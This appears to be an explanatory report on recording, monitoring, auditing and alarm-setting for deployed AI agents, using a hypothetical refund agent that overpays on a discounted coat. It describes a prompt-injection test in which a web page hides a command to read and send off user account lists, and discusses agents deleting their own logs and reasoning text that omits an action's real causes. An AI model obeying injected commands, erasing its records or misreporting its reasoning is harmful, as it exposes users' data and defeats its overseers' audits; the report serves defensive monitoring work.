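# Monitoring, security and risk review of AI agents in companies, and how their outputs are assessed over time

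## What is an AI agent workflow, and why does it need checking after launch?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, match invoices to payments and fix software. An agent workflow is a business process in which one or more agents do some of the steps, alongside ordinary software and people. Agents act on business systems as well as write text, so they can move money, change records or disclose personal data by mistake. Companies therefore need to record what their agents do, limit what the agents can do and find out how often they go wrong. These practices have several overlapping names (observability, monitoring, evaluation, risk review). Most of the names are older than AI agents, and people in the field still disagree about what each one covers.

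### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The company adds written instructions, which set out the job and its rules, and a list of tools. These tools are outside software, such as an order database or a payment service, and each is listed with a name, a description and the values it needs. The model itself keeps nothing between steps, so the surrounding software provides memory by sending it the whole history of the case each time, sometimes with notes saved from earlier cases.

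These parts work in a loop, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes its standard form. The model receives the instructions and the task, and answers with a tool call, which is one request to outside software. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text. The model then either makes another call or writes a final answer. Yagubyan stopped the loop after ten rounds. A cap is necessary because nothing else guarantees that the loop ends. A run is everything the agent does on one case, from the first input to the final result. The run produces an output, which may be text, a decision or a change in another system.

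### One refund

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 200,000 refund cases a month. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders and issues refunds. Such products are on the market. Amazon Web Services added refund processing to its customer-service agents in late 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

A customer writes that a coat arrived with a torn seam and asks for the money back. The run goes like this:

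1. The agent calls the order database. The result lists a coat at $90, a pair of boots at $60 and, on a separate line, a discount of $18 on the coat. The customer paid $132 in all, $72 of it for the coat.
2. The agent looks up the refund policy. For damaged goods, the retailer refunds the price the customer paid.
3. The agent calls the payment service with the order number and an amount of $90.
4. The payment service checks that $90 is no more than the order total, sends the money and returns a success code.
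5. The agent writes the customer a polite message and closes the case.

The refund is $18 too large, but no software error has occurred. Every tool call succeeded, the payment was within its limit, and the customer has no reason to complain. If one case in a hundred goes wrong like this, the retailer loses $36,000 a month and gets no error messages.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents under stress, defines a task as having four parts: a description $d$, a starting state $S_0$, a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$ and a verifier $v$, which compares the states before and after and returns 1 or 0. The agent's tool calls turn $S_0$ into a final state $S_f$, and the run succeeds if $v(S_f, S_0) = 1$. In a test, someone has written $v$ in advance, for example to check that exactly $72 has left the account, but a live case has no verifier because nobody has worked out the right answer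 beforehand.

### Why testing before launch is not enough

The retailer should write a few hundred test cases, each with its own verifier, and launch once the agent passes them, but a pass may be luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different runs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a test can pass once and fail the next time even though nobody has changed the system. Suppose the agent gets discounted items right four times in five. A single test of that case will probably pass, but if 5,000 such cases then arrive each month, the agent will get about 1,000 of them wrong.

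Yagubyan measured this variation directly, giving six models from 2024 and 2025 the same 19 office tasks ten times each, 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any difference came from the model. One of the measures, tool sequence similarity, compares the order of tool calls across $N$ runs of a task:

$$\mathrm{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{j<j'} \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(s_j, s_{j'})}{\max(|s_j|, |s_{j'}|)}\right)$$

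Here $s_j$ is the list of tool names in run $j$, and the edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn one list into the other. If one run looks up the order, reads the policy and pays, and another skips the policy, the distance is 1 and the longer list has 3 entries, so the similarity is 0.67. The average similarity over all tasks was 0.87. The values the models put into the calls agreed less well, at 0.69 on a scale where 1 means identical, and the final messages matched word for word in under 5% of comparisons.

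Yagubyan found that differences in tool order were associated with failure. Tasks with a tool sequence similarity of 0.90 or more were completed correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others. Differences in the values passed to the tools did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That may be true of search phrases and date formats, which made up much of the variation, but a wrong value can matter to a retailer. The correct refund of $72 and the wrong one of $90 use the same tools in the same order, so their tool sequence similarity is 1 even though the amount is wrong.

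Newer models still have this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the supplier allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but 0.36 if it succeeds in four of the five runs. Consistency was low for all 15 models. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tests, but the most common violation across models was a wrong charge or refund.

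Repeating tests before launch helps expose unreliable agents. If runs are independent, an agent that is right 80% of the time passes the same test five times in a row with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so five runs would reveal at least one failure about two times in three. *ReliabilityBench* warns, however, that runs are often not independent. Repetition also doesn't cover cases that nobody thought to test.

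An agent that does well in testing may do worse with real customers. Developers often test service agents against simulated users, which are AI models playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and retail tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% when GPT-4o played the customer.

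In *UserProxyBench* (2026), one unchanged GPT-5.5 agent scored from 0.644 to 0.796 depending only on which model played the customer. This main result supports the general worry about testing agents with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues think simulated users make the agent's job easy by volunteering everything at once and never losing patience. *UserProxyBench* casts doubt on the first reason, because the agent's pass rate was slightly lower, by 4 percentage points, when the simulated user disclosed information too early.

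An average can also hide worse service for some groups. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 retail tasks to participants in four countries, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among Americans, it succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. Participants in both human studies were also role-playing with none of their own money at stake, so a retailer's actual customers could differ from the tests by more or less than these figures suggest.

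A retailer typically rents its model from one company and its order system from another, and either supplier can change its product after testing ends. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described keeping up with rapid vendor releases as a barrier to monitoring. In a more reassuring result, most models performed almost as well as before when Rabanser and colleagues renamed fields and changed date formats in the models' tools, though the experiment covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

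A change in what data means is harder to catch than a change in its format. Say the retailer notices the coat error and instructs its agent to subtract discounts from the listed price. A month later, the order system's supplier starts listing prices with the discount already taken off. The agent subtracts the discount again and refunds $54. All the old tests still pass because they use the old data. Engineers use the term "drift" for such changes over time, whether in the agent, its inputs or its surroundings.

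Few companies publish their agents' failures, so it is hard to say how often agents fail like this. Ismail Amla, an executive at the IT services firm Kyndryl, opens *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (2026) with a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against policy at an unnamed company. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Sinch, a vendor of customer-communication software, commissioned the survey. A rollback can have many causes, and neither source gives a failure rate.

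### Four questions about the same refund

The $90 refund shows how the field's main terms differ.

Observability is the degree to which people can use telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, to work out what the agent did in a single case and where the $90 came from. A good trace, the structured record of one run, lets an engineer see that the database returned the discount on its own line and that the amount in the payment call equals the list price.

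Monitoring means measuring a system in use, repeatedly or continuously, and comparing the results with what is expected. The measurements might include refunds per hour, failed tool calls and the average refund amount. Monitoring would probably miss the coat refund, because if one refund in a hundred is $18 too large, the average rises by only 18 cents, and a seasonal sale moves it by more than that.

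Evaluation means checking whether the refund was right and how many of the month's 200,000 cases were decided correctly. It requires grading criteria and a grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model (a model judge). A short program can check the amount by comparing the refund with the price paid, but it is harder to check whether the seam was really torn.

In a risk review, a company decides whether an agent may run and under what conditions, and documents the decision. For example, it decides whether the agent may pay out money at all, up to what sum, and above what sum the agent must wait for a person's consent.

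A company can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a retailer could keep flawless traces of every run for a year and never learn that it overpays for coats, because nobody scored the traces.

### NIST AI 800-4 and its six categories

The closest thing to an official overview of this subject is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, published in March 2026. It was produced by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works on testing AI systems. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. (The document gives attendance figures of 33, 26 and 157, which add up to 216, but elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) The team also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

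Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of an AI system once it is at least partly in operation, which includes evaluation after launch. They divide it into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the refund agent.

| Category | NIST's question | What the retailer might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | "Does the system continue to work as intended?" | Share of refunds that match the price paid and the policy |
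| Operational | "Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?" | Time per case, failed calls to the payment service, cost per run |
| Human factors | "Is the system transparent to humans and high quality?" | Whether customers understand a refusal; how often they ask for a person |
| Security | "Is the system secure against attacks and misuse?" | Messages with hidden instructions to the agent; repeated false claims from one account |
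| Compliance | "Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives?" | Refunds within legal deadlines; handling of personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | "Does the system promote human flourishing?" | Whether some groups of customers get refunds less often than others with the same claim |

The paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. For example, a customer who tricks the agent into making a payment causes both a security failure and a functionality failure. The last row is the least relevant to a single retailer, but the dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues measured suggests it still has some relevance.

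One reported barrier in functionality, the category that includes the coat example, is the lack of reliable correct answers to compare live results with. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far results may stray before somebody steps in. Under human factors, one participant remarked that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Customers overpaid by the refund agent are happy, so a survey would miss the errors that cost the retailer money. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

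The NIST report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terms for monitoring are still "nascent". NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, called monitoring "a vast and fragmented space in the AI sector". One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants did not agree on how often to measure, who should do it, or who should act on the results.

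Rao and colleagues report what experts said and what papers contained, but they did not test any monitoring method. Their literature search stopped in June 2025, before most of the agent studies described above came out. A retailer can use the six categories to check whether it has missed a whole kind of measurement, but it will have to look elsewhere for alarm thresholds and sample sizes.

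## What should be recorded when an agent runs?

The $90 coat refund produced no error message, so anyone who looks into it later depends on the records the retailer's software kept at the time. The main record is the trace, which consists of spans. Each span describes one step, such as a model call or a tool call, and has a name, a start time, a duration, labelled values (attributes) and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it.

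### The trace of one refund

The trace of the coat refund might look like this. Times are in seconds. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about four characters of English.

| Span | Parent | Step | Start | Duration | Tokens in / out | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0.0 | 8.4 | 9,950 / 255 | The whole run |
| 2 | 1 | `chat` | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1,900 / 45 | Model asks for the order |
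| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool get_order` | 1.6 | 0.2 | | Coat $90, boots $60, coat discount $18 |
| 4 | 1 | `chat` | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2,150 / 40 | Model asks for the refund policy |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool get_policy` | 3.3 | 0.1 | | Damaged goods: refund the price paid |
| 6 | 1 | `chat` | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2,900 / 60 | Model asks for a refund of $90 |
| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 5.5 | 0.7 | | Amount $90, success code |
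| 8 | 7 | `POST /refunds` | 5.6 | 0.5 | | Payment service checks the limit and pays |
| 9 | 1 | `chat` | 6.2 | 2.2 | 3,000 / 110 | Model writes to the customer |

All nine spans have the same trace identifier, and the parent column links them into a tree. Span 8 comes from the payment service's own computer and sits under the tool call that triggered it. The model's input grows from 1,900 to 3,000 tokens because the software resends the whole history each time it calls the model.

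The table has no column for errors because there were none. If the payment service had failed to respond in time, span 7 would carry the error type `timeout`, and the model might have tried again. An engineer who saw a second `issue_refund` span would then know to check whether the customer was refunded twice.

The mistake is visible only in the last column, in spans 3 and 7, and standard recording software omits that column by default.

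### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Programs written by different companies tend to record the same thing under different names. For example, a model's name might be recorded as `model`, `modelName` or `llm_model`, according to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and software for telemetry, has naming rules to prevent this, called semantic conventions. The main ones for AI are in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

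Every AI span needs an operation name. The operation is `chat` for a typical model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent. Other names cover steps such as fetching documents (`retrieval`) and setting up a new agent (`create_agent`). The most useful fields for the refund agent are these:

| Field | When to record it | Value for the coat refund |
|---|---|---|
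| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Always | `execute_tool` in span 7 |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `.name`, `.version` | When available | `refund-agent`, version 3.2 |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | When available | Links this run to the customer's other messages |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | When available | The model the retailer asked for |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | The model that answered |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `.output_tokens` | Recommended | 2,900 and 60 in span 6 |
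| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `issue_refund` |
| `error.type` | If the step failed | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `.result` | Only if the user opts in | Order number, $90, success code |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Only if the user opts in | The full text |

The field for the model requested and the field for the model that responded can differ. A retailer may request a model by a general name and get whichever dated version the supplier currently runs, so a change in the second field can reveal an unannounced update.

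OpenTelemetry records instructions, messages, answers, and tool inputs and outputs only if users opt in. It excludes messages and answers by default because they are often large and sensitive. With default settings, however, the trace of the wrong $90 refund could look exactly like the trace of a correct $72 refund.

OpenTelemetry describes two alternatives to recording nothing. A company can put the full text on the spans, which suits test systems and storage that meets privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive data or high volume, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. The version of the document from before June 2026 still had a "TODO" where a common format for those references should be. The retailer could also add a few attributes to every trace, such as the listed price, the discount and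 the amount refunded. Those three numbers would be enough to reveal the coat error without storing any of the customer's text.

Vendors' guides disagree on whether any of the AI conventions are stable. On the official pages, every field that starts with `gen_ai` has the status "Development", and only general fields such as `error.type` are "Stable". Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the conventions moved to a new repository in June 2026, when version 1.42.0 of the general conventions left only deprecated stubs behind. The old official page now contains only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The new repository had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

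Monitoring can break when field names change. According to a version history by Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A chart that counts model calls by the old field would go blank after an update, even though the agent was working normally. To ease such changes, OpenTelemetry asks existing recording software to keep its old names until the user sets a switch, so two services in one company may use different names for the same thing. The retailer should note which version each service follows and check raw spans before trusting a supplier's claim of compatibility.

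### How records stay linked, and how they come apart

Span 8 belongs to the refund's trace only because the agent's software told the payment service which trace it was part of. It did so with a line in the web request called `traceparent`, in a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C):

`00-7c1e0a94d2f84b6b9a35e8d01f6c2b47-b6f0a3c91d42e875-01`

The first part is the format's version, the second is the trace identifier, the third identifies the calling span (here span 7), and the last shows whether the caller is keeping the trace. The payment service copies the trace identifier into its own span and records span 7 as its parent.

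Older systems use other formats, and Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* lists several. If the agent writes one format and the payment service reads only another, the service starts a new trace with a new identifier. The refund still goes through without triggering an alert, but the retailer has two unlinked records of it. Elastic, another monitoring vendor, advises customers with a mix of old and new software to keep sending both its own header and the W3C one.

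Links also break when one program starts another on the same computer, because no web request passes between them. GitLab's *W3C Trace Context (TRACEPARENT) Propagation to CI Jobs* describes a case in the company's product for running automated jobs on software code. Each chain of jobs got a random trace identifier, so it appeared unrelated to the chain that started it. One remedy is to pass the identifiers through environment variables, which are settings that a new program inherits from the one that started it. In September, OpenTelemetry (2026) was still asking for help to stabilize this method.

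A related header, baggage, carries labels such as a session number to every later service. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) warns against putting sensitive data in baggage because all of those services can see it. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* gives a similar warning about environment variables.

The problem is worse in a system with several agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that answers engineers' questions about computer systems. One agent, the orchestrator, splits up each request and passes the parts to specialist agents, which write database queries, match data formats or draw charts. Five of the six agents record their model and tool calls, each in its own log. If a chart is wrong, the cause may be the orchestrator's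 choice of agent, the query or the drawing, and an engineer has to combine the logs to find out which. According to the paper, engineers could find the cause directly if the agents passed the trace context to one another.

Without a shared identifier, the engineer has to match entries by time and content. Suppose the retailer split its refund agent into two, one to decide and one to pay, with separate logs. At 200,000 cases a month, a case arrives every 13 seconds on average and takes 8.4 seconds. If arrivals were random around the clock, about 73% of runs would overlap with at least one other, and daytime peaks would push that higher. Matching by order number would usually work, but not if a customer sent two claims about the same order.

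### What an audit needs besides the standard fields

A linked trace is enough to reconstruct the steps of the refund, but an auditor also wants to know who was responsible for the payment and which rules applied. OpenTelemetry's fields for agents, model calls and tool calls don't cover the person who delegated a task, the permissions in force or an approval, so the retailer has to add its own fields for them.

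| Record | Entry for the coat refund | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Names requested and returned, supplier's address | Reveals a change by the supplier |
| Prompt and policy | Fingerprint of the exact text of each | Settles whether the agent had a rule about discounts |
| Tools | Version of each tool and its description | Reveals a change in what "price" means |
| Acting identity | The refund agent's own account | Separates its payments from those of staff and other agents |
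| Delegation | The customer who made the claim; the manager responsible for the agent | Identifies who asked and who answers for the result |
| Permissions | May refund up to the order total | Shows whether the payment was within the agent's powers |
| Approval | None; the rule that made it unnecessary | Distinguishes an exempt payment from a skipped check |
| Final state | Payment ledger after the run: $90 paid out | Confirms what the success code only suggests |

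The fingerprint in the second row is a hash, a short code calculated from the text. It changes if anyone edits even a single character, so it is more dependable than a version number, which people forget to update. If a person approved a payment, the record should include the exact amount and recipient they saw, in case the agent changed either afterwards.

A company should record the version of the software that serves a model, as well as the exact model, because both can affect an agent's behaviour. Siddharth and colleagues ran the same Llama 3.3 model behind two gateways, the software that passes requests to a model. Behind one of them, whenever the agent's instructions were in their usual place, the model ignored the results of its tool calls and repeated the same call until it hit a limit. The cause was the way the serving software formatted the text.

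A separate program should read the final state from the ledger, because a payment service can accept a refund that the bank later rejects. If the retailer stores the state before and after each run, it can write a verifier for discounts when it discovers the coat error and run it over months of old cases.

### What the agent reports and what the computer did

Most of the spans in the refund trace come from the agent's own application, which reports the calls visible to it. For a narrow tool such as `issue_refund`, these spans are fairly complete. But when an agent can run commands on a computer, a single "run script" span can cover hundreds of opened files, new programs and network connections. The application may record a success even if the script sent a password file to a stranger.

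*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that monitors agents from outside the application. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core. One program reads the traffic between the agent and its model at the point where the encryption software handles it as plain text. Another records which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they contact.

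AgentSight then links the model's text to the computer's actions in three ways. It tracks which programs start other programs, so that it can attribute anything the agent starts, directly or indirectly, to the agent. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer. It also searches for file names, web addresses and commands that appear in both the text and the action. A second language model, in the role of a security analyst, reads the combined record and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

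The team tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led to a web page. The page contained a hidden command to read the computer's list of user accounts and send it off. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the stated task. In the second case, a research agent running on GPT-4o mini kept repeating a failed web search with the same wrong values. In the third, six coding agents delayed one another by locking the same files.

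These cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms. It could also link an action to the wrong text if the two happened to occur within half a second of each other. The researchers measured the slowdown on three coding jobs, running each three times with the method and three times without it. The slowdown ranged from 0.4% for compiling code to 4.9% for writing it, averaging 2.9%. The 4.9% was a difference of 1.1 seconds, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so part of the difference may be chance. The timings also don't include the cost of running the second model.

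Tracing of this kind is becoming ordinary. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF software in October. It lacks AgentSight's analyst model, and OpenTelemetry *eBPF Instrumentation*, its documentation, states that it cannot derive business events automatically. A refund is a business event, so although system-level tracing on the retailer's computer would confirm that the agent contacted the payment service, the ledger is better evidence of what was paid. The method therefore suits coding agents better than the retailer's agent.

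### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that text if the supplier provides it. For the coat refund, the text might be: "The policy refunds the price paid. The coat's price is $90." An engineer would see that the model had read the policy but overlooked the discount. The text is also input for the model's next words, so it can influence the payment.

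An agent's recorded reasoning may still leave out what mattered most. A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its message to the customer, so the reasoning may not be a complete or accurate account of the causes. A retailer's agent might grant a refund partly because the customer sounded angry, but write only that the damage was clear. The retailer can test this by rerunning the case in a test copy of its systems, several times with an angry message and several times with a calm one that states the same facts. If the angry messages get more refunds, tone had an effect even though the reasoning never mentioned it.

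Zheng and colleagues call the model's traffic the "intent stream", which overstates how well it shows intent. The traffic is good evidence of what the model received and what it stated. An auditor should rely on the tool calls and the ledger to establish what the agent did.

### How much to keep

The refund agent's text takes up little space. One run uses about 10,200 tokens, or 41 kilobytes, even though the trace stores much of the history four times. A month's 200,000 runs take up roughly 8 gigabytes.

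Long runs are another matter. If each of $n$ model calls adds $k$ tokens to the history, and the trace stores the full history every time, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} ki = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If a coding agent makes 200 calls and each call adds 500 tokens to the context, logging the full context every time takes about 10 million tokens, or 40 megabytes, for a single run. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards cuts that to 100,000 tokens.

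Companies also save space by sampling, which means keeping only some traces. The simplest method decides at the start of a run whether to keep the trace and passes the decision along in the last part of `traceparent`. All services have to follow the same decision. If the agent and the payment service each kept a random 10% independently, only 1% of refunds would have both halves. Deciding early takes few resources, but nobody knows yet how the run will turn out. With a 1% sample, the retailer would keep 2,000 traces a month. If one case in a hundred goes wrong, about 20 of those traces would contain an overpayment. If a customer disputed a particular refund, there would be a 99% chance that its trace had not been kept.

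The other method decides whether to keep a run after it has ended. The retailer could keep every run with an error, every refund above $500 and a random 2% of the rest. This requires enough memory to hold all spans until the decision, and it works poorly for a run that waits overnight for someone's approval. The coat refund was small and had no error, so it would be kept only if it fell in the random 2%. The retailer should store that percentage with the trace, because each randomly kept run represents 50 runs in later estimates of the error rate.

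For payments, a sensible compromise is to keep a short audit record of every run, with the entries in the table above, and to sample only the bulky text. OpenTelemetry's design allows roughly the reverse, since the software that sends text to a separate store should run whether or not sampling keeps the span.

### Personal data and secrets

A complaint about a coat can contain a home address, a card number or a remark about an illness, and the order database adds the customer's purchase history. If traces include all of this, every engineer who can open them can see data that the order system may protect carefully.

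The safest place to remove such data is inside the application, before it reaches the telemetry system. OpenTelemetry supports this with a hook, which lets the company's own code change messages before they are recorded. Pattern matching is good at finding card numbers and email addresses, but it will miss "my neighbour at number 12 saw the parcel". It can also remove too much, since a filter that blanks out all numbers would delete the $90. The retailer can replace each customer number with a code calculated from it using a secret key, so an investigator can still see that three claims came from one person. A hash without a key is weak protection because anyone can hash every possible customer number and look for a match.

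Passwords and access keys should never enter the trace. The tool's software can add a payment key after the model has produced the call, which keeps the key out of both the model's text and the trace.

Access and storage time should depend on the type of data. Engineers need timings and error codes daily. Few people need to read customers' words, and the store should log each time someone does. A company might reasonably keep full text for some weeks and the audit record for years, subject to legal retention periods.

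### Protecting the record from the agent

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of its mistakes, even unintentionally. An agent with permission to free up disk space might delete old logs, and an attacker who controls an agent would have good reason to delete them. The IBM system includes an agent that prunes traces to cut storage costs. In tests, it solved 22 of 30 scenarios and chose the best sampling method in only 5 of the 9 cases where it carried out a policy. Given those results, it seems wise that the agent asks the user before applying a policy.

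The retailer should therefore send records to a store under a different account, where the agent can at most add entries, not change or delete them. Having the payment service write its own record of each refund is better still, because the agent cannot leave out an entry it doesn't write.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each record $r_i$ gets a code that depends on the record and on the code before it:

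$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes the coat refund from $90 to $72 in the log, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes or delete the most recent records, so the retailer should regularly copy the latest code to a place that the log's administrators cannot alter. The chain does not detect actions that were never logged or records that were false when the agent wrote them.

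The logging software is open to attack because customers write some of the text that passes through it. In June 2026, Datadog highlighted a batch of reported weaknesses in parts of the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry. They included injection and memory exhaustion, and Datadog advised a review wherever untrusted data can reach the program. A hidden instruction in a customer's message can also remain in a trace until a model such as AgentSight's analyst reads it.

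Records can also stop arriving. OpenTelemetry points out in a November 2026 post that an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. The retailer can tell the difference by comparing the number of refunds in its ledger and its audit log. If the ledger contains 6,700 refunds by the agent for a given day and the audit log contains 6,450, 250 refunds are missing from the log, and somebody should find out why.

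## Which signals should be watched, and when should an alarm sound?

A monitoring signal is a number that software calculates regularly from telemetry or business records, such as the gap between the 6,700 refunds in the ledger and the 6,450 in the audit log. An alarm is a message that a signal has crossed a limit. A single run can also trigger one, for example by issuing a refund larger than the price the customer paid. It is hard to choose limits that catch real problems without sending staff too many false alarms.

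### Signals for the refund agent

| Group | Examples | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service health | Time per run, failed tool calls, missing traces | An outage or a slow supplier | Wrong refunds that go through smoothly |
| Cost | Tokens and model calls per run, daily spending | An agent stuck in a loop | Mistakes in runs of normal length |
| Tool use | Order of calls, skipped policy lookups, repeated payments | A change in how the agent works | Correct calls with wrong amounts |
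| Policy breaches | Refund above the price paid, refund after the deadline | Violations of any rule a program can check | Unwritten rules; whether the seam was really torn |
| Business results | Total refunded, average refund, share of claims refused | Errors large enough to move the totals | Small errors, rare errors and errors that cancel out |
| User behaviour | Repeat contacts, corrections, abandoned chats | Problems that customers notice | Errors in the customer's favour |

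Of these signals, only a policy check would reliably catch the $90 coat refund, and only if somebody had thought to compare refunds with the price paid. The retailer should write as many such rules as it can before trying statistical methods. Some of the other signals, such as a burst of claims from new accounts, also help to spot attacks.

### What customers and staff do

A repeat contact is a second message from the same customer about the same order within, say, seven days of the case closing. The retailer should calculate the repeat-contact rate only for cases that closed at least seven days ago. Customers with newer cases have had less time to write again, so including them would make the most recent days look better than they were. The rate is therefore always a week behind.

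Corrections come from customers ("the boots, not the coat") and from employees who change a refund. An employee's correction is better evidence because the employee has looked at the order, but the number of corrections depends on how many cases employees check. If they correct 40 of 1,000 cases in one month and 20 of 500 in the next, the number of corrections has halved, but the error rate among checked cases is still 4%.

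Abandonment is the hardest of these signals to interpret, because a customer who leaves after the agent's answer may be satisfied or may have given up. The retailer can check whether those customers later phoned, wrote again or disputed the charge with their bank. These signals are also useful because customers don't have to fill in anything. Rao and colleagues list the burden of monitoring on users as one of the field's open questions.

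Employees who work alongside the agent leave similar evidence. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, notes that ordinary usage dashboards can't distinguish an employee who tries an AI tool twice a week from one whose work it has transformed, because both count as active users. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant, for example, counts anyone who has used it once in 28 days. An agent can also pass every quality test while the staff it was meant to help stop using it. Young proposes using usage records to infer how much a group has changed the way it works, and has tested the idea on synthetic groups of users. Young acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the method's thresholds against real outcomes.

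Young would measure teams above a minimum size and never individuals, partly because people who know a system scores them may stop using the tool honestly. The same caution makes sense for the retailer. If the retailer ranked employees by how often they overruled the agent, some would stop correcting it, and the company would lose one of its better signals.

### Fixed limits

The simplest alarm goes off when a measurement crosses a preset limit. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that write data-processing code. It issues a warning when a step drops 30% of a table's rows and a critical alert at 90%. The developers tuned these limits on 30 tasks in six fields. Some legitimate steps, such as adding up daily sales by month, also remove many rows, so the 30% limit has to allow for some of them. The developers found that after a 90% drop, later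 steps always produced wrong answers. The monitor uses ordinary rules, so it needs no model calls and doesn't share the weaknesses of the model it checks. It also tracks costs to prevent runaway spending.

Fixed limits suit the refund agent where there is a clear reason for the number. The coat run made four model calls, so an alarm at 12 calls would catch most loops. Percentage limits need more care because the agent handles only about 46 runs in ten minutes, so one failed payment makes the failure rate 2.2%. A 2% limit over ten minutes would trigger an alarm for every isolated failure. To avoid this, the retailer could add a minimum of five failures or use a longer window.

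A fixed limit also works badly for any signal that normally varies with the time of day or the season. A number of refunds that is normal on the Monday after Christmas would be alarming at three in the morning in June.

### Moving baselines

A moving baseline compares each new value with recent ones. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, starts by working out how many standard deviations each new value lies from the recent average. The result is called a z-score:

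$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measure over a moving window of recent values. Suppose the average refund in an hour is usually $80, with a standard deviation of $3.60. An hour with an average of $90.80 has a z-score of 3 and is worth checking. The coat error raises the average by 18 cents, which is a z-score of 0.05.

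A short window should not include the value under test, because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation, which makes the value look less extreme. Among ten values, none can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from an average that includes it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the value under test when comparing whole runs, but includes it when comparing documents within a run, of which there are typically about ten. One of the paper's timing checks had a limit of 3 standard deviations and produced no findings, perhaps for this reason.

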